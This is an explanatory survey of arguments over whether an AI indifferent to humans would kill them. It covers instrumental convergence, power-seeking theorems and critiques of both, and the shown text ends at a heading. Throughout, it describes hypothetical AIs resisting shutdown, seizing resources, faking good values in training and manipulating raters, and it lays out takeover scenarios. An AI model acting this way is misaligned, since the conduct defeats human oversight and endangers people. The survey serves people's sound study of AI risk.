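# Would a powerful AI that is indifferent to humans wipe them out?

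## What it means for an AI to be indifferent to humans

Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are based on the assumption that an AI would be very capable and would have a goal of its own that does not include people's welfare. They do not depend on the AI hating people. The question is whether such an AI would leave people alone, push them aside, kill a great many of them, or kill everyone.

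People often compare an indifferent AI to a logger who wants timber and has nothing against the animals in the forest. Many of the animals die anyway, because they live in the trees being cut down. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draw a similar parallel with the way human control of the environment has threatened other species. Judging how far such parallels hold requires evidence about how people actually treat animals.

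*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recommends asking what an AI system's objective is, which actions are open to it and whether anyone can step in, rather than "Will AI hate humanity?", which it calls the wrong question. People readily describe a system that plans and negotiates as ambitious or resentful, and this habit makes the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. In this debate, an AI "wants" something if it picks its actions because they tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it is conscious.

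### Goals, indifference and malice

A final goal (or terminal goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, people make plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give this example in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

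Suppose a company tells an AI to compute digits of pi, and the AI's final goal becomes computing as many as possible. More computers would let it compute more digits, so it has reason to want computers and the factories and electricity they need. It also has reason to stay switched on, because otherwise it would stop computing digits. It need not value survival for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a coffee-fetching robot that would dodge a truck only because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were crushed. If sacrificing itself would somehow get the coffee delivered, the robot might do it more readily than a person would.

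Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. For example, factories would be about as useful to an AI whose goal was to make diamonds as to one whose goal was to compute digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make the pi-computing AI humane. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated and defended both theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

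Although the AI in the example is told what to do, developers often shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and the resulting goal may differ from the one they had in mind. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game. Its developers rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or conduct depart from what its developers intended. The company in the example presumably wanted the planet to stay habitable as well as some digits of pi, so an AI whose only goal is to produce digits is misaligned, even though it follows the wording of the order.

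Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. We can define exactly how this differs from malice with an invented scoring rule. Suppose the AI picks whichever plan scores highest, and let *D* be the number of digits it computes and *H* the number of people alive.

- Indifference: the score is *D*.
- Malice: the score is *D* − *kH*, with *k* above zero. The AI would give up some digits to have fewer people.
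- Slight concern: the score is *D* + *eH*, with *e* above zero but tiny. The AI would give up a few digits to have more people.

Now suppose that all *H* people will die unless the AI gives up *c* digits. The slightly concerned AI gives them up if *eH* is larger than *c*. The indifferent AI would not give up even one digit to save everyone, but it would not give up one to kill anybody either. If killing people means giving up digits and gaining nothing in return, only the malicious AI has a reason to do it.

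An indifferent AI could still pay attention to people. The pi computer would need engineers and electricians for a while, and it might be courteous and dependable for as long as that helped it compute more digits. Bostrom warns that if such an AI came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from cooperating with it, it would stop cooperating at once.

Researchers disagree about whether a real AI would be completely indifferent to humans. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), argues only about an AI that is utterly indifferent, and adds that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the entire problem of alignment. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that preferences form messily and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. If a powerful AI would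 give up very little by sparing people, Christiano argued, even a tiny preference for doing so would matter more than the incidental effects of grabbing resources. An AI might also mildly want people gone.

### The remark about atoms

Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the worry in 2008. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else" (quoted in Adam Bales, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, 2024). He was writing about an AI with molecular machinery that could rebuild matter on the scale of the solar system.

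If an indifferent AI kills people to use their atoms, the deaths are a side effect. Its plan would work just as well if it could get the same atoms without anyone dying. If it kills people because they might switch it off or build a rival, the killing is a means of stopping them from interfering. Bostrom mentions both reasons in one footnote, where humans "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources." Malice would be a third case, in which the deaths themselves were the AI's goal.

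Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) sorts possible deaths in much the same way. AIs might kill people to gain or keep power. People might die as a by-product of industrial expansion, as AIs rapidly build factories, power plants and computers on Earth and then in space. Or an AI might actively want to kill people, which is the only one of these three causes that indifference rules out.

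Taken literally, the remark is true only of an AI so insatiable that it would not forgo even the small amount of material in human bodies, and Bales thinks it far from established that AIs will have goals of that kind. The wider point does not depend on the literal reading because, as Soares observes, an AI that used up the sun would kill people without needing their bodies for anything.

### Four outcomes

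In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, land, computers and weapons are all power in this sense. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. Many of the scenarios involve a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. There are at least four things that could happen to people.

| Outcome | Who is alive | Who shapes the future |
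|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | Nearly everyone | Humans |
| Humans survive without control | Most people or all | AIs |
| Most people die | A minority | Probably AIs, though survivors might keep or regain control |
| Everyone dies | Nobody | AIs, if anything does |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could retain control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly ask that people be able, through their institutions, to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AIs act. Humanity could also lose control of some AI system without losing control of the future. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without the internet collapsing.

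The outcome in the third row can happen without a takeover. Greenblatt points out that a failed takeover attempt might kill many people and leave the survivors in charge of what remained. Extinction, in the fourth row, means the death of every human. That is harder to bring about than the death of most, because people live scattered across the globe and differ in how much they depend on power grids and supply chains. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to reach all the survivors.

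### Surviving without control

Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Bales uses the word more loosely, to cover losses that can be partial or temporary, and distinguishes three kinds.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power means the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. The word "illegitimate" matters because having power over someone does not always harm them. An honourable basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent daily life, such as food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's say in civilisation's future.

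People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Nobody on Earth would have to go hungry or take orders from a machine, but humans would have no part in nearly everything that happened afterwards. This might happen if the AIs cared a little about people, or if they did not care at all but humans had weapons so destructive that Earth was not worth fighting over.

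Bales also finds a gap in the usual argument, because "AIs will gain power" does not entail "humans will lose it." The pi computer has reason to want power to do things, and one party can gain that kind of power without making anyone else worse off. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich, for example, and the patients benefit too. Power over people is different, because someone has to be subject to it. So the argument needs an extra premise, and Bales considers two.

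One premise is that the AI would find it useful to control people. That holds only in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to overpower humans but still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. The other premise is that the AI would take resources that people need. It could ruin people this way even if it didn't need them and they posed no threat to it. This premise matters most for an indifferent AI, and Bales thinks it is most plausible for AIs whose goals cover vast stretches of space and time.

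Bales mostly leaves aside whether it would be a catastrophe for humans to survive without control. Joseph Carlsmith addresses the question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. By that definition, the number of deaths doesn't determine whether an event is an existential catastrophe. One simple version of the definition, which Ord describes without committing to it, compares the best future still open to humanity with the best one it could have reached before. If people kept one planet but lost the chance to settle the rest of the galaxy, their best remaining future may be worth a small fraction of the earlier one.

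Carlsmith grants that one can question whether disempowerment qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Ord would count new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity", so his definition could include a galaxy of AIs with lives worth living. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the cosmos. Soares doubted that they would still say so on reflection. For anyone who agrees with the commenter, the difference between the second and fourth rows of the table is most of what is at stake.

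### The chain of questions

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini divide the general case for alarm into four parts: why AIs would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build such systems. For the narrower claim that an indifferent AI would wipe people out, the evidence has to answer these questions:

1. Does the AI seek resources?
2. Does it seek them without limit?
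3. Does it succeed in taking them?
4. Does its success kill everyone?

The second depends largely on the kind of goal the AI has. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", with closed-ended ones, such as "have fun tonight". An AI with the goal of computing a thousand digits of pi could finish on a laptop, while one with the goal of computing as many as possible would never finish. But Bostrom notes that even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, if doing so didn't set back any of its other goals. Many AIs with modest goals could also together deprive people of what they need, which Bales compares to a plague of locusts.

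The chance that everyone dies by this route is the chance of a yes to the first question, times the chance of a yes to each later one given the yeses before it. With invented figures of 90, 60, 50 and 30 per cent, the AI takes what it wants in 27 per cent of cases and everyone dies in about 8 per cent. (Malice, or people misusing an AI, would add other routes.)

So a person can accept the first step and deny the last without contradiction. The pi computer might rent every data centre it could pay for and harm nobody. Or it might defeat humanity, then leave people a habitable Earth because it cared about them very slightly. Christiano's view is close to the second case, since he took the risk of takeover seriously but doubted that everyone would die. Bales doubts an earlier step, guessing that AIs will not seek power insatiably. Yudkowsky and Soares accept every step. In *Instrumental Convergence*,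 another page of their supplement, they write that the issue is "not malice, but indifference", and they expect a superintelligence with almost any goals to remove people's ability to interfere and then try to claim the stars.

Resolving these disagreements requires different kinds of evidence. An experiment in which an AI resists shutdown helps show whether AIs pursue instrumental goals at all, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI that defeated humans would leave any of them alive.

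## The argument that almost any goal calls for resources

The claim that an AI would seek resources began as an argument about rational agents in general, years before anyone could test it on a capable system. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued against the idea that an AI with a harmless goal would itself be harmless. In a March 2008 talk on the paper (transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He predicted that, unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

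Omohundro considers any system, whatever its design, that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Such a system has reason to improve its own software if it can, because it would benefit from the improvement for the rest of its existence. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so a system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove them first, if doing so didn't take too many resources. At the limit, it would maximise expected utility, which means giving every outcome a number for how desirable it is, weighting the numbers by probability, and taking the action with the highest total.

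A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win while it is switched off, so it protects itself. It also seeks more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them. Omohundro (2013) makes the core argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*: most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes.

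### Five goals that many agents would share

Some readers objected that "drive" suggests a human-like urge. According to *Instrumental succession*, Bostrom recast the drives as instrumental values for a similar reason. His 2012 thesis has two halves. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Therefore, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five:

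- **Survival.** An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its goals.** If its goals change, its future self will work towards something else. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books.
- **Better thinking.** A more capable agent finds better plans.
- **Technology.** Control over more powerful tools makes most projects easier.
- **Resources.** Energy, materials and money serve nearly any purpose, and an agent can trade what it cannot use.

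These tendencies have exceptions. For example, Omohundro allows that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals see it, because a credible threat of retaliation deters attack.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that building a superintelligence might, by default, lead to existential catastrophe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged this claim, writing only that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing this outcome.

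Yudkowsky and Soares hedge much less. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a superintelligence to a driver, since drivers have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares picture an AI with perhaps millions of strange preferences, some of which can never be fully satisfied, whereas Bostrom's examples have a single final goal. They also argue that the AI would have reason to hurry, because the people who built it could build another superintelligence, which might take a share of the universe or destroy the first. Other things being equal, the AI would choose quick plans that leave few decisions to anyone else, since those are less likely to go wrong.

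### Where convergence enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case into six premises about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them.
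2. There are strong incentives to build and use such AIs.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some of the AIs that people deploy do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
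6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. If power helps with almost any goal, an AI with a slightly wrong goal will tend to have a reason to seek power, and designers cannot avoid the problem just by choosing a different goal. Carlsmith's version of the thesis covers only AIs that are making plans in pursuit of a problematic objective. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. That could do great harm, but the AI would not be seeking power unless it did something like hack into other computers to calculate its routing better.

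Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce an AI that plans for the wrong goal but never considers plans that involve seeking power. He suspects this would be hard to achieve, because the AI would have to keep overlooking such plans even though it understood enough to see them. He put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

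### Useful things that nobody pursues

The second half of Bostrom's thesis does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and would probably fail anyway. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it takes to get it, how likely you are to succeed, how bad failure would be, and what else you could do. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or redesign its own mind would delay the milk.

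He also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then more power is always useful. But a supply of birthday candles is always useful too if an AI gave up nothing to get it, and nobody concludes from this that AIs will stockpile candles.

The usual reply is that the drawbacks of seeking power shrink as an agent becomes more capable. Carlsmith observes that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people seem unambitious partly because power is hard for them to get, and a superintelligence might find many things as easy as crossing the street. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligence would face only small drawbacks means assuming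 something about its desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing that without empirical evidence.

Gallow's answer is a good one when we know nothing about the AI's desires. It is weaker once we suppose a particular goal, because then we can count the cost in units of that goal. Take the AI that computes digits of pi, and suppose, with invented numbers, that it produces a million digits a day and has *T* days left. It could stop for *b* days to build more computers and then run *k* times as fast, with a probability *q* that somebody shuts it down for trying. It then expects:

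- *T* million digits if it carries on as it is;
- (1 − *q*) × *k* × (*T* − *b*) million digits if it expands.

If the building takes ten days, doubles the AI's speed and carries no risk, expanding is worthwhile whenever the AI has more than 20 days left. A more capable AI that could do the building in one day would need only a little over two days. Greater capability therefore makes expanding worthwhile over shorter periods, assuming only that the AI wants digits. But if expanding carries an even chance of the AI being shut down, doubling its speed is never worthwhile, however long it has. At the same odds, a thousandfold increase would be worthwhile if the AI had 11 days.

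If more resources would be useful to an AI with an open-ended, long-term goal, it is often reasonable to conclude that the AI would pursue them, provided that it can expand quickly or safely enough. The milk-fetching AI has no such reason to pursue more resources, however clever it is.

### How far the pursuit would have to go

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that he thinks people run together:

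- **Goal Realization:** certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

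Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most would dislike doing it. The argument for alarm needs the third claim, but many of its defenders state only the first. Thorstad finds that the best-known theorems about power-seeking do not establish the third claim either.

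Thorstad's examples, however, depend on scruples that an indifferent AI would not have. If robbing a bank would produce more digits of pi, only the factors on Gallow's list could deter the pi computer: what the robbery would require, its risk and the alternatives. How far the AI would then go depends on how many resources its goal can use. So Thorstad's distinction gives more reason to doubt that people will build an indifferent AI than to think such an AI would hold back.

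### Whether training errors would produce indifference

According to what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, people will soon deploy many misaligned AIs, and these AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

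He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so strongly that the amount it could realistically get outweighs the loss to humans. In the earlier scoring rule, *D* + *eH*, underweighting means *e* is too small, and swamping means too many digits are at stake. So an AI could care a fair amount about people and still sacrifice them if its score kept rising with every galaxy it turned into computers.

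Known training errors are much milder than this. When researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but notes that many of the examples come from very simple systems and that none is nearly severe enough to support the argument. He expects training on a broad range of situations to reduce such errors.

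Thorstad also thinks language models grasp what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so it can run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this. It refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and end suffering.

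Defenders of the argument can reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. An AI could give GPT-4o's answer because it shared the concern, or because it had learned that people approve of such answers. Thorstad grants that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by saying so. Carlsmith argues that the human ratings used in training track good behaviour only while people can understand what the AI is doing, and that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might earn high ratings by hiding things from the raters or manipulating them. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* suggested that AIs might find it easier to learn to fake good values than to adopt them, in which case training could favour AIs that fake them.

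These replies make the GPT-4o conversation poor evidence of good values, but they don't show that training produces complete indifference. An AI that learned human concerns imperfectly might still have some of them. The defenders need a reason to expect errors large enough to remove nearly all concern for people or to outweigh whatever remains, and the small examples don't provide one.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

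An AI has to keep a goal for some time to carry out a long plan. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. On their view, it requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have, so it no longer applies to a goal once an agent has dropped it.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she doesn't paint. According to the three philosophers, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

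A critic in the LessWrong discussion replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and knows her choice will prevent it. Other commenters said the answer depends on how an agent evaluates the future. An agent that judges every future day by its current goal will protect that goal, but one that judges each day by the goal it will have then has no reason to. One commenter noted that the second kind of agent would want to switch at once to a very easy goal.

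Southan agreed that real AIs might plausibly be of the protective kind, but said this would be an extra assumption about how they are built, since rationality alone doesn't guarantee it. He also stressed that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. Even if the paper is right, an AI that might later lose interest in pi could still have a use for more computers now.

### More resources than what?

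Nathaniel Sharadin finds a different gap in Bostrom's argument, which requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he concludes that to judge whether an action promotes a goal, we should always compare it with another specific action. The natural view is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but the comparison can't always be with doing nothing. If an applicant is certain to get a job by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, although it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

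He then argues that seeking extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but that this is dangerous only if those are the AI's only options. People could make sure that AIs had access to moderate amounts. Similarly, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he will do better to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but his neighbours needn't worry if he has other food in the house. Seeking extreme rather than moderate resources would be alarming, but it does not help with many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

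Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. The argument still fails on this account, because giving an extra dollar to a millionaire who wants to buy gum doesn't make the world more like one in which the millionaire has bought some.

A defender could say that vast resources would make even an easy task slightly more certain, as Bostrom's paperclip maker might keep rechecking its count. But the gain would be tiny, and trying to get vast resources is risky. Sharadin makes the same point about open-ended goals, where having more resources might always help but trying to get more might not. His doubt is strongest for an AI that could easily lose a struggle with humans. In the pi example, his doubt steadily weakens as *q* falls or *k* rises.

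### Weak goals and limited goals

This argument assumes an AI that plans in pursuit of a goal. Gallow asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and manage your finances without wanting anything, though he sets the question aside. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts notes that people call a system goal-directed if it relentlessly maximises something, but also if it only loosely tends to bring certain things about. Economic pressure for useful AIs might produce only the looser kind. So even an AI agent that carries out long tasks might not look for the plan that extracts the most from the planet.

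Omohundro's argument about consistency gives some reason to expect drift towards the relentless kind, but only where the AI would gain more than it lost by making its preferences consistent. Carlsmith expects AIs that plan mainly because planning is useful, and says it would be a substantial comfort if systems that don't plan could do the same jobs. One alternative is Eric Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats this model as a way that advanced AI could avoid being agentic by default, but allows that there may be pressure towards agency.

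Even an AI that plans relentlessly might have a goal that gives it little use for the planet. The argument is much weaker for a bounded goal, such as computing a thousand digits of pi, because once the AI has finished, it needs more resources only to recheck or protect the result.

An AI with a satiable goal always benefits from more resources, but each addition helps less than the last. Suppose an AI's satisfaction is *R*/(*R* + 1), where *R* is the number of data centres it has. With 99 data centres its satisfaction is 0.99, and even controlling the whole world could not raise it above 1. If trying to seize everything carried a 2 per cent chance of losing everything, its expected satisfaction would fall to about 0.98, so it would not try. An AI whose satisfaction rose in proportion to *R* would accept that risk. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent, the satiable AI would accept it too. Satiable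 goals therefore offer the most protection while humans can still resist.

A short-term goal, as with the milk, leaves an AI no time to benefit from acquiring resources first. This protection lasts only while the goal stays short-term, and a developer who wanted an AI to run a company for years would have to give it up. Some unusual goals also count against acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and Sharadin mentions the goal of belonging to the middle class.

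Nobody knows how common open-ended goals would be among powerful AIs. Sharadin says that Bostrom gives no reason to think that most possible goals are open-ended. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this objection by picturing an AI with a great many preferences, only one of which would need to be open-ended. If 9,999 preferences were easy to satisfy and one had no limit, the AI could satisfy the 9,999 and use all its remaining resources on the last one. It would still leave people enough to live on if one of its modest preferences was to do so, and if that preference outweighed what the AI could gain by taking those resources.

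## What mathematical models of power-seeking prove

Nobody can list the goals that powerful AIs will have, so several researchers have tried to prove something about most of the goals an AI could have. Their proofs build on a simple kind of counting. Suppose an AI must choose between two doors. The first leads to one room, where it will stay for good. The second leads to a hall with three rooms, where it can choose one to stay in for good. If we give each of the four rooms a random reward, each is equally likely to have the highest, so the best room is behind the second door three times in four. An AI that cares only about its reward will therefore usually pick the second door, even though it doesn't value having a choice. With 99 rooms off the hall, it would pick the second door 99 times in 100.

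### Rooms, rewards and shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extended this reasoning to a large class of environments. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

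The paper's main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can never return to the start. Shutdown is a single state with no way out. Each room has an entrance and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can visit the upper corner but can't stay there.

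Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how much reward the agent could collect from a given state, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from that state. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

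Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. From a corner of the right-hand room, the agent can collect the larger of two rewards at every step, which averages 2/3, so that corner has a POWER of 2/3. The lower corner of the left-hand room falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers the upper corner can be there only every other step.

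These figures depend on which reward functions we average over. If we knew that the agent's only reward came from being shut down, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about "most" reward functions, in a special sense. Any eight rewards can be assigned to the eight states in different ways, and there are 40,320 such arrangements if the rewards are all different. Going right is better than going left for most reward functions if, for every set of eight rewards, at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left.

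The proof pairs each arrangement of rewards with the one made by swapping the rewards of the two rooms. If left is better in one arrangement, right is better in its pair, because the agent can do anything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand one. So at least as many arrangements favor right as favor left. There can be more that favor right, because some of them have no counterpart that favors left. For example, if both upper corners have a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent does better on the right, where it can stay in the upper corner, and swapping the rooms' rewards leaves the arrangement unchanged.

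This argument works at any discount rate, but few environments are so symmetrical. Turner and colleagues proved a more widely applicable theorem about agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If one set of long-run possibilities contains a copy of another, such agents tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is only one state, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it better for the player to stay alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

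"Most" can mean a modest majority. If the eight rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, going right is best in about 47 per cent of cases, going left in 29 per cent and shutting down in 24 per cent. The bias against shutdown grows with the number of possibilities that shutting down rules out.

The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite environment that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AIs rarely learn optimal policies in complex environments. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory to learned policies. The original paper also describes an environment in which seeking POWER would not be optimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, and a few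 very large rewards can raise it.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them.

### A region the AI does not care about

An earlier model comes closer to describing an AI that takes resources from people. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. An action can change the region, use up resources or produce new ones, and the agent can use the resources it produces in any region at the next step. At the end, the agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores.

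The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. An AI that computes digits of pi in space might be indifferent to the region where humans live. It would act there only to get resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it replaces all the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

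They prove three theorems:

1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent has to spare. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes some.
3. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region a little, provided that it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose in the region.

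The third theorem covers the slightly concerned AI with the score *D* + *eH*. If it values each person at a thousandth of a digit, it would give up at most eight million digits for all eight billion people. A machine that produces a million digits a day would make that many in eight days. If the resources of the human region would yield more than eight million digits, every optimal strategy involves taking some of those resources.

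To show how much an agent might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain enough 0s to use up the energy, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If the agent wants 1s in that region too, it turns some of the bits into 1s and burns nearly all the rest. People who lived there and wanted some other pattern would not get it in either case, so an AI that cares about a region is not necessarily good for the people in it.

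This theorem comes closest to describing the loss of human habitat, because the humans in its model occupy a place that contains energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly a hundred million joules of chemical energy. They point out that larger supplies in space would not by themselves protect Earth, because the agent could take both. It would leave Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded.

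Several assumptions make this conclusion easier to reach. The agent can act in every region at once, so working on Earth never keeps it from working elsewhere. It knows what its actions will do. The model includes other agents only as predictable parts of a region and has no natural way to represent the agent's own destruction.

The second theorem is also limited, because it proves only that every optimal strategy takes something from the region, which could be just the sunlight that falls on one desert. The agent in the toy universe takes nearly everything because every bit is equally easy to burn and every unit of energy has a use. A real AI would leave nothing only if taking the resources were worthwhile for every part of the Earth that people need.

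Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, but doesn't find this surprising. He writes that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that the model gives no reason to expect an AI to put a low value on the human region. Designers would choose the values, and if they chose a high one, the AI would move resources into the human region instead of out of it. They could also teach the AI to give a lower value to any option that people would probably judge catastrophic.

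The second of these safeguards looks better than the first, because in the toy universe an agent that puts a high value on the human region fills it with 1s, whatever the inhabitants want. Neither safeguard would help people already facing an indifferent AI.

### Goals drawn at random

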